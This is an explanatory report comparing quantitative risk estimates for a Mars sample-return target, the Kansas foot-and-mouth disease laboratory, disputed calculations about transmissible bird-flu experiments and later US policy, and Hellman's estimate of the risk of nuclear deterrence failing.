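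Samples brought back from Mars raise the opposite danger, that a spacecraft might carry harmful organisms to Earth. Planners have discussed a target of keeping the chance of releasing unsterilised material below one in a million, and McCoy and colleagues suggest basing the calculation on Clipper's model. Engineers can test seals and capsules, so they have better evidence about release than about whether a Martian microbe could grow on Earth or do any harm.

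If the containment analysis is sound, meeting the target also limits the chance of harm from a release to at most one in a million. If a release were certain to kill all eight billion people on Earth, that risk would mean 8,000 expected deaths, far more than Kent's 120 for a collider. The target is reasonable only if a release would very probably be harmless, and the containment calculation does not include that probability.

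## A livestock-disease laboratory in Kansas: from 70% to 0.11% in two years

In 2010 American officials had to decide whether a new laboratory in Kansas could contain the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease. Scientists had studied this virus since 1898, whereas planners who want to bring samples back from Mars have to contain organisms that may not exist.

Foot-and-mouth disease rarely infects people, but it spreads very easily among cattle, pigs and other cloven-hoofed animals, and an outbreak can badly damage a country's livestock trade. The United States has had no cases since 1929. Since 1937, federal law has barred the live virus from the mainland unless the Secretary of Agriculture permits it. Government scientists have worked with the virus since the 1950s on Plum Island, nearly two miles off Long Island. Officials chose the island because it was hard to reach and had no livestock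 outside the laboratory, according to the National Research Council.

In January 2009 the Department of Homeland Security chose Manhattan, Kansas, as the site of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility (NBAF), which would replace the ageing laboratory on Plum Island. About 10% of the country's cattle live within 200 miles of the site, according to the National Research Council. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, doubted the department's evidence that scientists could study foot-and-mouth virus safely on the mainland. Congress therefore barred the department from spending money on construction until it had assessed the risk at the site and the Council had reviewed the assessment. The Council's 2010 review was unfavourable, so Congress renewed the ban and demanded a revised assessment covering the laboratory's expected 50-year life.

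### Two figures for two different events

In 2010 the department concluded that the laboratory posed "extremely low risk" compared with the risk of the virus arriving from elsewhere. It had not estimated the risk from elsewhere or calculated the laboratory's total risk over 50 years from its own figures. According to *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks*, the last chapter of the National Research Council's 2010 review, the department's estimates implied a nearly 70% chance over that period that virus from the laboratory would cause an infection outside it, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion.

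The Council thought even this could be too low. For example, the department had left out the daily washing of animal pens, which would throw large amounts of virus into the air.

In February 2012 the department's second assessment estimated a 0.11% chance of an accidental release over 50 years. The table compares the two results, as given in the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012). The annual figure for 2010 assumes the risk is the same every year.

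| | 2010 assessment | 2012 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A release that causes an outbreak | An accidental release |
| Scenarios counted | The two most likely | 142 |
| Probability over 50 years | About 70% | 0.11% |
| Probability per year | 1 in 42 | 1 in 46,000 |
| Most likely cause | Workers carrying virus out in their airways or on objects | Earthquakes and tornadoes |

The 2012 figure includes releases that infect no animals, which the 2010 figure excludes, and it also covers many more scenarios. Both differences should have raised the 2012 figure, so the estimated risk of an outbreak fell by even more than the factor of 1,100 between the two annual figures.

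A change this large could reverse the decision. If an outbreak costs $9 billion to $50 billion, a 70% chance of one means an expected loss of $6.3 billion to $35 billion, at least five times the $1.25 billion the laboratory eventually cost to build. With a 0.11% chance, the expected loss is at most $55 million.

### Where the fall came from

Architects had completed 65% of the design by the second assessment, and the Council accepted that the better plans might explain some of the fall. The department also assumed that a new rule would require anyone working with infected animals to wear an N95 respirator, a close-fitting mask that filters the air. Workers without masks had accounted for about half of the earlier 70% estimate. Even if masks had eliminated that risk, the chance of an outbreak would still have been around 40%.

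Most of the fall must therefore have come from other changes, and the Council pointed to new assumptions about human error and how much virus could escape. In the second assessment, earthquakes and tornadoes were about 20 times as likely to release the virus as the laboratory's ordinary operations. This implies that the department put the combined risk from mistakes, faulty equipment and contaminated waste at roughly 1 in a million per year. In 2010 the two largest risks of this kind totaled 1 in 42 per year, more than 20,000 times as high.

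A chance of one in a million is hard to reconcile with experience. In 2007 the virus escaped from a laboratory in Britain and caused an outbreak. If 100 laboratories had each worked with the virus for 50 years, each with a 1 in a million chance of an escape per year, the chance of any escape would have been 0.5%. A new building should be safer than older ones, but probably not by that much. The Council also thought such tiny risks were inconsistent with those of most complex industrial systems.

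### One pathway: an infected animal, a worker and a mask

The National Research Council's *Evaluation of Accident Event Modeling* (2012) examines a sample of the department's calculations. In one of them, a worker breathes in virus from infected animals and carries it out of the building. The department used an event tree, as Rasmussen's team had for reactors. It started with the amount of virus available, which each safeguard reduced by one factor if it worked and by another if it failed. The result depended on several inputs:

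1. **Virus in the air.** The department used two studies of the virus that animals breathe out, which covered only two types of the virus. The Council knew of at least four other studies that had found much higher concentrations. The department had also left out virus from urine, faeces, saliva and dust.
2. **Wearing the mask.** The department assumed that workers would always wear one.
3. **Failure of the mask.** The department put this at 2.5%. A published study had found a failure rate of about 25% when masks fitted poorly, and the department assumed a tenth of that because the laboratory would require masks to fit. It also cited a study of people using masks in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, but the Council pointed out that the failure rate there was around 75%.
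4. **Virus carried out.** The department relied on experiments from 1969 and 1970 that had measured how much virus people carried in their noses after contact with infected animals.

If most of the risk on this pathway comes from failed masks, a failure rate of 25% makes the risk ten times as high, and a rate of 75% makes it 30 times as high. If the air also contains ten times as much virus, and the chance of infection rises in proportion, the risk becomes 100 or 300 times as high.

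The last input may have made the estimate too high. In later experiments at Plum Island and at Pirbright in Britain, showering and changing clothes were enough to stop workers from spreading a couple of strains. The department cited two papers on these experiments but calculated the risk from the older data. Researchers at several institutes had also decided that N95 masks were unnecessary, and the Council suspected the department had added them to its procedures only because of the 2010 result. If the later results hold for other strains, the department may have overstated the risk from this pathway in both assessments, and the failure rate of the masks hardly matters.

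### Optimistic inputs with a conservative label

The department described its inputs as conservative, but the Council found many of them optimistic. For accidents such as spills from a shipment, the department assumed 36,000 infectious units of virus per millilitre. The Council called this at least 100 times too low for cultures that staff would handle every day. That criticism is a little too strong, because the Council gave the usual range as 100,000 to 10 million, which is about 2.8 to 280 times the department's figure.

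The department also assumed, with little justification, that in at least one pathway the laboratory's workers would make several times fewer mistakes than similarly skilled workers elsewhere. When sources disagreed, it sometimes chose the one that gave the lowest risk. Multiplying several inputs that are each ten times too low can make the result thousands of times too low, the reverse of the compounded conservatism in the EPA's cancer estimates.

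The label changes what readers think the figure means. If all the inputs had been conservative and the list of pathways complete, 0.11% would have been an upper bound, but with optimistic inputs it was not. The word "conservative" can also mislead. In 2010 the Council wrote that many of the first assessment's numbers were probably "conservative estimates of risk", by which it meant that they were too low.

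The department's way of averaging made some results lower still. The department calculated results from low, middle and high values of its uncertain inputs, then averaged them with weights of 5% for the 5th percentile, 90% for the median and 5% for the 95th percentile. The Council called this "purely ad hoc". For a lognormal quantity whose 5th and 95th percentiles are a tenth of the median and ten times the median, the method gives 1.4 times the median, about half the true mean. If those percentiles are a hundredth of the median and 100 times the median, the method gives 5.9 times the median, but the true mean is 50 times.

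The National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Conclusions*, which closes the 2012 review, also criticises the department for treating all events as independent. The event trees left out power failures, which could disable several safeguards at once. They also treated equipment as either working perfectly or not at all, so they could not represent a filter that had become less effective without setting off an alarm. The department had done too little sensitivity analysis for anyone to tell how much these choices mattered.

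### Earthquakes, tornadoes and "quibbling over small numbers"

The Council thought the department had overestimated the largest part of the 0.11%, the risk that an earthquake would cause a release. Eastern Kansas has few serious earthquakes. The department had used the probability of slow ground shaking, with a period of one second, which mainly threatens taller buildings. It should have used faster shaking for a low building, and the Council estimated that this mistake made the hazard's estimated probability about 20 times too high. The department also ignored how well the building would resist an earthquake, which may have inflated the risk by several more powers of ten.

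For tornadoes, the department assumed that no virus would escape in winds of up to 228 miles per hour, the building's design limit, and that all the available virus would escape at around 260 to 280. It had not analysed how likely the building was to fail at each wind speed. The Council thought this approach also overstated the risk.

Ron Trewyn, vice-president for research at Kansas State University, which hosts the laboratory, concluded that the true risk was probably below 0.11%. He called the dispute "quibbling over small numbers", as Ziegler reported in *NBAF's Real Risk Is Still Anyone's Guess*. But he had corrected only the errors that made the figure too high. If earthquakes and tornadoes add nothing, and three of the inputs to the operational risk are each ten times too low, the total risk is about 1 in 1,000 per year, or 5% over 50 years. That is about 45 times the department's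 figure, and the expected loss would be between $450 million and $2.5 billion.

This calculation is only illustrative, because nobody knows how many of the inputs were wrong or by how much. Greg Baecher, who chaired the 2012 review, wouldn't say whether the errors balanced out. He told Ziegler that none of the numbers could be trusted to judge the risk. He was most worried about human error, and gave the example of a technician who is more likely to make a mistake during an earthquake. The department had ignored this dependence.

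### A poor assessment of a sound design

The National Research Council warned readers not to infer from a poor assessment that the building was poorly designed. It found that the plans appeared sound and in line with international standards, although it had not been asked to judge the laboratory's safety. Its *Evaluation of Design, Operations, and Response Planning* reports that the architects had dealt with the design problems raised in 2010 and strengthened the building against tornadoes. These improvements did not depend on whether the chance of an outbreak was really 70%.

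The decision to fund construction didn't depend on the figures either. Congress had required the department to finish half of the design and submit a revised assessment, and the Council to review it. It had not set a maximum risk or required the Council to approve the assessment, so a result of 5% would also have met its conditions. The Council concluded that the assessment was "technically inadequate in critical respects", but the governor of Kansas and the state's two senators could say that the department had met all of Congress's conditions. Builders broke ground on the laboratory's power and utility plant in 2013 and on the laboratory itself in 2015.

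The Department of Homeland Security's website presented the two assessments as parts of an "iterative" process, and the Council had also described the first as a step in one. Before either assessment, according to the veterinary publication dvm360, the department had defended its choice of site by arguing that the risk depended on design and operation, not location. The Council agreed only in part. It considered the risk of a release much the same for any laboratory of this kind, but thought the risk that the virus would then infect animals and spread depended largely on the site. Virus that escaped in Kansas could reach a veterinary college next door and many cattle farms within a few miles, whereas Plum Island had no livestock nearby.

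### The laboratory in 2026

The laboratory has not yet handled live foot-and-mouth virus, so neither figure can be checked against experience. Its sections for the two lowest of the four biosafety levels are open, but the virus requires the third. According to the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Suitability of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility's Design* (2026), the department took over the building in February 2024 without a complete commissioning report, which shows whether every system works as intended. By September 2025 a contractor had listed 115 kinds of fault, 16 of which could cause the laboratory to fail the inspection required before it can handle dangerous microbes. The faults included problems with room seals, air supply and air pressure. The inspector general put the cost of repairs, new tests and running laboratories that could not do their intended work at $78.4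 million.

Engineers test a building like this to find faults before any virus arrives, so these faults don't show that the 0.11% was wrong. But the Council had warned in 2012 that the estimate would hold only if the laboratory was built, maintained and run as the department assumed. Most of the faults also occurred in several places, and many occurred in hundreds. If many rooms have the same defective seal, their leaks are not independent, but the 2012 assessment treated all events as independent.

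The Department of Agriculture stopped research on Plum Island in 2025 but kept its diagnostic service running. It expects approval in spring 2027 for biosafety level 3 work in Kansas. As of July 2026, it had no date for level 4 work, in which scientists plan to study animals infected with viruses that can kill people.

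## Experiments on transmissible influenza: opposed estimates from similar data

In a dispute over bird flu experiments, two estimates that started from the same accident reports differed by a factor of 40 million, compared with about 1,100 for the two Kansas laboratory estimates.

H5N1 bird flu has killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it doesn't spread easily from person to person. In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, reported that they had altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. The groups wanted to know whether H5N1 could cause a pandemic and what warning signs to look for in nature. Critics feared that a laboratory worker would catch an altered virus and start a pandemic.

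The US government's biosecurity advisers first asked the journals to leave out some details, then changed their minds in March 2012 (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). The researchers voluntarily paused this kind of work for about a year.

In May 2014, Lipsitch and Galvani calculated in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* that ten laboratories doing such experiments for ten years would have a nearly 20% chance of at least one infected worker. That December, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, who directed a centre for health security, extended the calculation to the number of deaths.

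### From one infected worker to a pandemic

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, multiplied four inputs:

1. **Infections per year.** From 2004 to 2010, American laboratories licensed to handle especially dangerous microbes reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. These laboratories had operated for 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year), which gives about 0.2% per laboratory-year.
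2. **Chance of spread.** A simulation of an infected worker gave a 10 to 20% chance that the virus would escape control. Simpler models gave 5 to 60%, and Lipsitch and Inglesby used this wider range.
3. **Share of the world infected.** Past influenza pandemics infected 24 to 38% of people.
4. **Death rate.** Nobody can know this for a virus that doesn't yet exist. They used 60%, close to the recorded rate for H5N1, as the worst case, and 1% for a much weakened version.

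The first two inputs give a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. With a world population of seven billion, the other two give 20 million to 1.6 billion deaths in a pandemic. Multiplying these ranges gives 2,000 to 1.6 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. These are the corrected figures from *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2015). The original article gave 2 million as the lowest death toll, which did not fit its own total, because 0.01% of 2 million is only 200.

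Even 2,000 expected deaths is about 17 times the 120 that Kent thought no government would accept for a collider. The ends of the range come from setting every input low and then every input high. If the inputs are independent and lognormal, and each one's range is a 90% range, the 90% range for the result is narrower, from about 5,000 to 630,000. The death rate contributes most of this uncertainty because it varies by a factor of 60.

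Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative. They said it might be too high because most such work takes place in laboratories with extra safeguards, and because a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. They said it might also be too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include work at other biosafety levels while the four infections come only from level 3, and because laboratories in some other countries may be less careful than American ones.

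### Fouchier's 33 billion years

Fouchier objected that average accident rates did not reflect the precautions in his own laboratory. His staff worked with the virus inside sealed cabinets, handled animals in pairs, were vaccinated against H5N1 and took antiviral drugs after any possible exposure. His reply, *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (Fouchier 2015), began with the same American reports but counted only viral infections, of which there were none. About 10,000 people a year had access to the laboratories, for a total of 70,000 person-years, so he put the rate below one infection per 70,000 person-years. He then reduced this estimate for each precaution.

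| Step | Multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Infections with viruses, per person-year | | below 1.4 × 10^-5 |
| Sealed cabinets, masks, training and working in pairs | 0.1 | 1.4 × 10^-6 |
| Vaccination | 0.35 | 5 × 10^-7 |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 0.2 | 10^-7 |
| Chance that an infection spreads, from his critics | | 0.05 to 0.6 |
| Vaccinated, treated workers shed less virus | 0.01 | 5 × 10^-4 to 6 × 10^-3 |
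| Quarantine | 0.01 | 5 × 10^-6 to 6 × 10^-5 |
| Virus spreads less well in people | 0.5 | 2.5 × 10^-6 to 3 × 10^-5 |

Multiplying 10^-7 by the last line gives between 2.5 × 10^-13 and 3 × 10^-12 per person-year. Ten people had access to Fouchier's laboratory, so he expected an infection to occur and spread far less often than once in 33 billion years. He called this risk "negligible", given that the Earth is only about 5 billion years old.

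The evidence for these factors varies. Trials in the general population support the factors for vaccination and antiviral drugs. Fouchier reasoned that quarantine would cut an infected worker's contacts from about 100 people to one or none. He acknowledged that nobody had measured the combined effect of the cabinets, training and other precautions, and assumed that they cut infections at least tenfold.

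### The input that matters most

The table compares the two calculations per laboratory-year.

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected worker | 2 × 10^-3 | 10^-6 | 2,000 |
| Chance that the infection spreads | 0.05 to 0.6 | 2.5 × 10^-6 to 3 × 10^-5 | 20,000 |
| Infection that spreads | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 2.5 × 10^-12 to 3 × 10^-11 | 40 million |
| Deaths if it becomes a pandemic | 20 million to 1.6 billion | no figure | |

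Fouchier thought his critics' death toll was unrealistic, but his conclusion doesn't depend on a lower one. Even with 1.6 billion deaths, his highest probability estimate gives only 0.05 expected deaths per laboratory-year.

The chance that an infection spreads affects the expected death toll most. Fouchier's infection rate combined with his critics' estimate of spread gives about 0.8 to 960 expected deaths per laboratory-year. Their infection rate combined with his estimate of spread gives about 0.08 to 100. Replacing either of these two inputs alone with the critics' estimate could make the work unacceptable to someone who would tolerate only a few expected deaths.

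Part of the gap in infection rates comes from counting people instead of laboratories. The laboratories in the American reports had an average of 34 people with access, and Fouchier's had ten, so counting people lowers his figure by a factor of 3.4 before he allows for any precaution. This is reasonable if the risk depends on how many people have access, but not if ten frequent users spend as many total hours with the virus as 34 occasional ones.

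### What no infections can show

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, called Fouchier's starting rate "conceptually and statistically invalid". Fouchier had taken the absence of infections in 2,044 laboratory-years as proof that the rate was below 1 in 2,044. They instead applied the rule of three, which gives an upper limit on the rate of an event that has not yet occurred.

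Suppose an accident has probability p in each laboratory-year, independently of other years. The chance of no accidents in n laboratory-years is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A record of n laboratory-years without an accident therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/n. If the rate were 1/n, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no accidents. The Moon would have had the same chance of surviving if the risk had been at the collider bound that Kent criticised.

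For 2,044 laboratory-years, the limit is about 0.15%, three times Fouchier's figure and not far below the 0.2% his critics used. This limit is too low, because many of those laboratories worked with bacteria or at other biosafety levels. If a quarter of the laboratory-years involved viruses at level 3, the limit would be about 0.6%. The absence of viral infections therefore gives little reason to prefer one side's starting rate over the other's.

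The same applies to Fouchier's point that a decade of transmission studies had produced no recorded infections. He later wrote that "just over a handful" of laboratories had done this work with bird flu. Six laboratories working for ten years give 60 laboratory-years, and having no recorded infections in that time rules out only rates above 5% per laboratory-year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby preferred data from the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, whose level 3 laboratories had three infections in 634,500 hours of work between 1982 and 2003. At about 2,000 hours a year per full-time worker, this is 317 years of full-time work, which gives an infection rate of about 1% per worker per year. The 95% range is wide because there were only three infections, running from about 0.2% to 2.8%.

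These data measure time spent in the laboratory, whereas the newer reports count people with permission to enter it. The four level 3 infections in the newer reports amount to 1 in 17,500 per person with access, about 165 times lower than 1%, and this difference is hard to explain. If hours of work explained all of it, the average person with access would have spent only about 12 hours a year in the laboratory. Under-reporting and safer practice since 2003 may explain some of the difference. With the 1% rate, the largest disagreement is about infection instead of spread, because Fouchier's final infection rate was 1 in 10 million per person-year, 100,000 times lower.

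### Precautions that depend on noticing the accident

Drugs and quarantine help only if somebody notices the exposure. Fouchier thought that electronic monitoring and visual checks made an unnoticed exposure unlikely. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that in most past laboratory infections, nobody could identify the cause.

A small share of unnoticed exposures would greatly change the result. Suppose staff notice 99% of exposures, and the drugs prevent 80% of the infections that would follow. The unnoticed 1% get no drugs, so they cause about 5% of all infections, and those infected workers go home as usual. Even if Fouchier's two factors of 100 hold for everyone else, the average chance of spread falls only about 20-fold, not 10,000-fold, ignoring the effect of vaccination on the unnoticed cases. His final probability becomes about 500 times higher. The factors are dependent because an infection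 is evidence that the precautions have failed.

His critics also thought he had counted some precautions twice. Many laboratories in the original reports already vaccinated their workers and treated them after exposures, so the 0.2% rate partly reflected those measures. A vaccine may not exist for the strain in question, and nobody can know in advance whether drugs will work against an altered virus. The critics estimated that an infected worker would be 5 to 8 times less infectious if both worked, rather than 100 times. They called Fouchier's factors of 10 for laboratory safety and 100 for quarantine arbitrary, but accepted that a fair assessment should give some credit for extra safeguards.

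Some accidents bypass the safeguards entirely. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed three incidents in which staff had moved dangerous material out of high-containment laboratories because they thought it was harmless. Fouchier pointed out that none caused a known infection. But if a mislabelled sample had a 1 in a million chance per year of infecting someone in another laboratory, and such an infection had a 10% chance of spreading, the annual probability of an infection that spreads by this route alone would be 10^-7, more than 3,000 times Fouchier's highest total. For his figure of 33 billion years to be right, every omitted route, including theft, would have to be far less likely than that.

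Fouchier described his adjustments as conservative, but Lipsitch and Inglesby called his assumptions "anticonservative" because he used large factors for effects that nobody had measured. Their own rate of 0.2% is a lower limit for the average level 3 laboratory in those reports. Fouchier's laboratory was specially built, so it may well have been safer than average, but it would be hard to show that it was 2,000 times safer.

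### Ferrets and people

Fouchier argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would spread less well between people. He only halved the chance of spread to account for this, so it affects his estimate much less than quarantine does. He also thought the true death rate of H5N1 could be orders of magnitude below 60%, because people with mild infections rarely see a doctor and go uncounted. Lipsitch and Inglesby found little evidence that many cases had been missed, but did not consider the question settled.

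They also pointed out that this argument weakened the case for the experiments, which used ferrets to predict which viruses might spread between people. If only a quarter of the altered strains were dangerous to humans, and nobody could tell which, the estimated risk would fall by a factor of four. That would still leave at least 500 expected deaths per laboratory-year, and health officials who used the results to identify dangerous strains in nature would be wrong at least three times out of four.

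Fouchier compared the risk with that of natural pandemics, which had occurred about once every 30 years, and concluded that the next pandemic was far more likely to come from nature. His own estimate supports that conclusion, but his critics' estimate does not. By their figures, ten laboratories would have a 0.1% to 1.2% chance of causing a pandemic each year, compared with about 3.3% for a natural pandemic.

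Some evidence suggests that a laboratory could start an influenza epidemic. An H1N1 strain reappeared in 1977 and circulated until 2009, and Lipsitch and Galvani say it is thought to have come from a laboratory accident. Fouchier answered that nobody knows what happened, that containment was poor at the time, and that researchers were also testing influenza strains on people. The case is therefore weak evidence of how often modern laboratories fail. If the virus did escape from a laboratory, though, it shows that one failure can spread a virus around the world.

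### Fourteen expected deaths a year

Lynn Klotz and Edward Sylvester had also used the American accident reports in a 2014 paper on laboratory escapes. Their work put the chance that an infected worker would carry a pathogen into the community at about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, then asked what would happen if many laboratories did such work. If each has a probability P of an escape per year, the chance of at least one escape from n laboratories in y years is

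E = 1 − (1 − P)^(ny).

If each of 30 laboratories has a 0.2% chance of an escape each year, the chance of at least one escape in ten years is 45%. With Fouchier's infection rate of 1 in a million per laboratory-year, it is only 0.03%. Klotz then assumed that an escape would have a 10% chance of causing a pandemic, and that the pandemic would infect a fifth of the world's population and kill 10% of them, or 140 million people. Even with Fouchier's infection rate, this came to 4,200 expected deaths over the ten years, or 14 per laboratory per year. Klotz thought no ethics board would approve a study expected to kill 14 people a year.

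Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, objected that far fewer than 30 laboratories did this work, which lowers the total but not the estimate of 14 deaths a year per laboratory. His objection to the 10% chance of spread matters more. He put that chance at about 1 in 100,000 or less, which reduces the estimate per laboratory to about 0.0014 deaths a year or less.

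In comments sent to the government's biosecurity board and filed with the Foundation for Vaccine Research's *Where Should the Red Lines Be Drawn* (2015), Klotz answered that Fouchier could not control an undetected infection once the worker left the building. This is probably the best reason to put the chance of spread much closer to 10% than to Fouchier's figure.

In the same reply to Klotz, Fouchier accepted his critics' points that his factor of 10 for laboratory safety needed further analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some strains, and that safety measures could not prevent someone from deliberately stealing a virus. He did not publish a revised probability in that reply.

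### Gryphon's relative risks

The US government commissioned its own assessment from Gryphon Scientific, a private contractor, which delivered it in April 2016. Gryphon mostly avoided the argument about infection rates by comparing altered viruses with unaltered ones. Data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes were too scarce to support a reliable absolute probability.

If r is the chance of an infection, s the chance that it spreads and d the number of deaths that follow, the relative risk of an altered virus is

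(r × s_altered × d_altered) / (r × s_original × d_original).

If the same people handle both viruses in the same laboratory, the infection rate r cancels out when the two risks are compared. An altered virus that is twice as likely to spread and equally deadly is twice as dangerous, whether r is 0.2% or 1 in a million. Lipsitch and Inglesby could agree with Fouchier on this despite their different infection rates. Abrahamsson made the same argument about comparing similar industrial plants.

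A relative risk can show which experiments deserve the most attention, but not whether any of them is safe enough. Doubling Fouchier's probability would still give a negligible risk, while doubling his critics' would give one far above any limit discussed for colliders. The ratio also becomes unstable when the original virus hardly spreads between people. If an altered virus has a 10% chance of spreading from an infected worker and the original has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the ratio is 1,000. If the original's chance is instead 1 in a million, the ratio is 100,000, although the altered virus is no more dangerous.

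In his comments to the board in 2015, Lipsitch had asked for separate estimates of the probability and the consequences, calculated per laboratory-year or worker-year. He also wanted the government to compare two influenza research programmes with the same budget, one with these experiments and one without. Unlike a comparison of two viruses, this would count the benefits of the safer research that the money could otherwise support.

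### From a funding pause to a ban

Epstein attributes the American funding pause of October 2014 to accidents at government laboratories earlier that year, which involved live anthrax, forgotten vials of smallpox virus and a contaminated influenza sample. None of these estimates caused the pause, which covered new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Lipsitch and Inglesby's article appeared two months after the pause began. They submitted it to the biosecurity board to support the pause and to call for a quantitative assessment, and Gryphon's report was the government's attempt at one.

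In January 2015, Fouchier used his estimate to argue that the government should restart the work quickly, but the pause lasted until December 2017, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. Gryphon's report and the board's recommendations contributed to the framework that replaced it. The framework required extra review for work that would create a pathogen that was "likely highly transmissible" and "likely highly virulent", but it didn't define "likely" as a probability. Officials had to decide whether the benefits justified the risks without a maximum probability or number of expected deaths to guide them.

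The government published a broader policy in May 2024 that kept this weighing of benefits and risks. Epstein criticises it for dropping an earlier rule against creating a pandemic pathogen that would be very unlikely to arise in nature. For such a pathogen, the research could be the main source of danger, and the benefit of preparing for it would be small. Applying the rule requires judging how likely a pathogen is to evolve naturally, but not estimating how often laboratory workers become infected.

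In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a biological agent substantially more harmful. On 20 July 2026 the White House approved a replacement for the 2024 policy. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), the new policy bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of several listed outcomes, if the consequences for society could be serious. The outcomes include making an agent more transmissible or better able to evade immunity. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Wain-Hobson, a virologist writing for a group that campaigns against such work, reads the ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

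The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans research in "clear cases", on the judgement that the benefits don't outweigh the risks. The dispute between estimates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 33 billion is therefore irrelevant to those cases. Borderline projects may still receive funding after a risk-benefit analysis and an independent review, so their reviewers will have to weigh the same disputed inputs. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), carried by Huxiu, reports that Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, said the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict. It also reports that 40 projects halted in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

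The policy is due to take effect in mid-November 2026, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). It applies mainly to federally funded institutions, and Jones Day (2026) notes that stopping all such work in the United States would require new legislation.

A separate proposal could eventually improve the estimates. In August 2026, NIH, the main American funder of medical research, proposed that the institutions it supports should report every confirmed or potential laboratory infection and every incident at biosafety levels 3 and 4 (NIH 2026). The public can comment until 19 October. Better reporting would give a more reliable count of infections, but analysts would also need the number of hours worked at each level to calculate a rate.

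## Nuclear deterrence: a rough estimate used to argue that a policy is unsafe

Fouchier used a rough estimate to argue that his experiments were safe, whereas Martin Hellman used one in 2008 to argue that nuclear deterrence was dangerous. Hellman was a retired Stanford professor of electrical engineering, known for his work in cryptography. Deterrence means trying to prevent an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation, and it fails completely if full-scale nuclear war breaks out. Hellman searched the literature and consulted specialists but found no estimate of the failure rate. He then published his own in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* and concluded that the risk was unacceptable.

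### From a crisis over Cuba to full-scale war

Hellman worked alone and considered only one trigger, a crisis over Cuba like that of October 1962, when the United States found Soviet nuclear missiles on the island. Stanford University's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a handout for a course he taught in 2012, explains his four inputs:

1. **Events that could start a crisis.** He counted three in the 50 years from 1960: the American missiles placed in Turkey, President Reagan's threat to blockade Cuba again, and the American plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. This gives a rate of 6% per year.
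2. **Chance that such an event becomes a major crisis.** One of the three did, so he used a third. The rate of major crises is then 2% per year.
3. **Chance that a major crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon.** He assumed 10 to 50%, based on what participants in the 1962 crisis said.
4. **Chance that using one weapon leads to full-scale war.** He again assumed 10 to 50%.

The table applies Klotz's formula for repeated risks to a lifetime of 78 years, assuming that the annual probability stays constant.

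| Event | Probability per year | Probability over 78 years |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a nuclear weapon in a Cuban crisis | 0.2% to 1% | 14% to 54% |
| Full-scale war after a Cuban crisis | 0.02% to 0.5% | 1.5% to 32% |

People can easily confuse the two rows. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think*, a Stanford press release (Blackman, 2009), reported Hellman's view that a child born then had at least a 10% chance of dying early because of nuclear war. That is consistent with the first row, but the low end for full-scale war is only 1.5%. Getting from 1.5% to 10% requires adding other causes of war, which Hellman had not estimated.

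### Why Hellman thought a rough figure was enough

Hellman argued that even the low end of his range was far above the risk people accept from other technologies. He did not claim to know the risk accurately. On his argument, a policy that would be unacceptable even at the lowest plausible risk can be condemned without a better estimate. Kent had instead started from the upper bound and asked whether a collider would be acceptable if its risk were that high.

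His comparisons use several different limits:

| Limit | Maximum probability per year | Low end of the range (0.02%) divided by the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman's guess at the most that the vast majority would accept | 0.01% | 2 |
| Limit he derived from a 1957 report on accidental nuclear detonations | 0.0005% | 40 |
| Catastrophic failure of one modern nuclear power plant | 0.0001% | 200 |

He sometimes overstated these margins. In a comment carried by the Federation of American Scientists, he said the risk was at least 100 times above the limit he derived from the 1957 report, but the low end of his estimate is only 40 times above it. The Stanford University handout also says deterrence is at least 1,000 times riskier than living beside a nuclear plant, but at the low end it is only 200 times riskier. The handout adds that even if his estimate were 100 times too high, the risk would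 still be ten times too great. Starting from the low end, the risk would be too great by a factor of only two.

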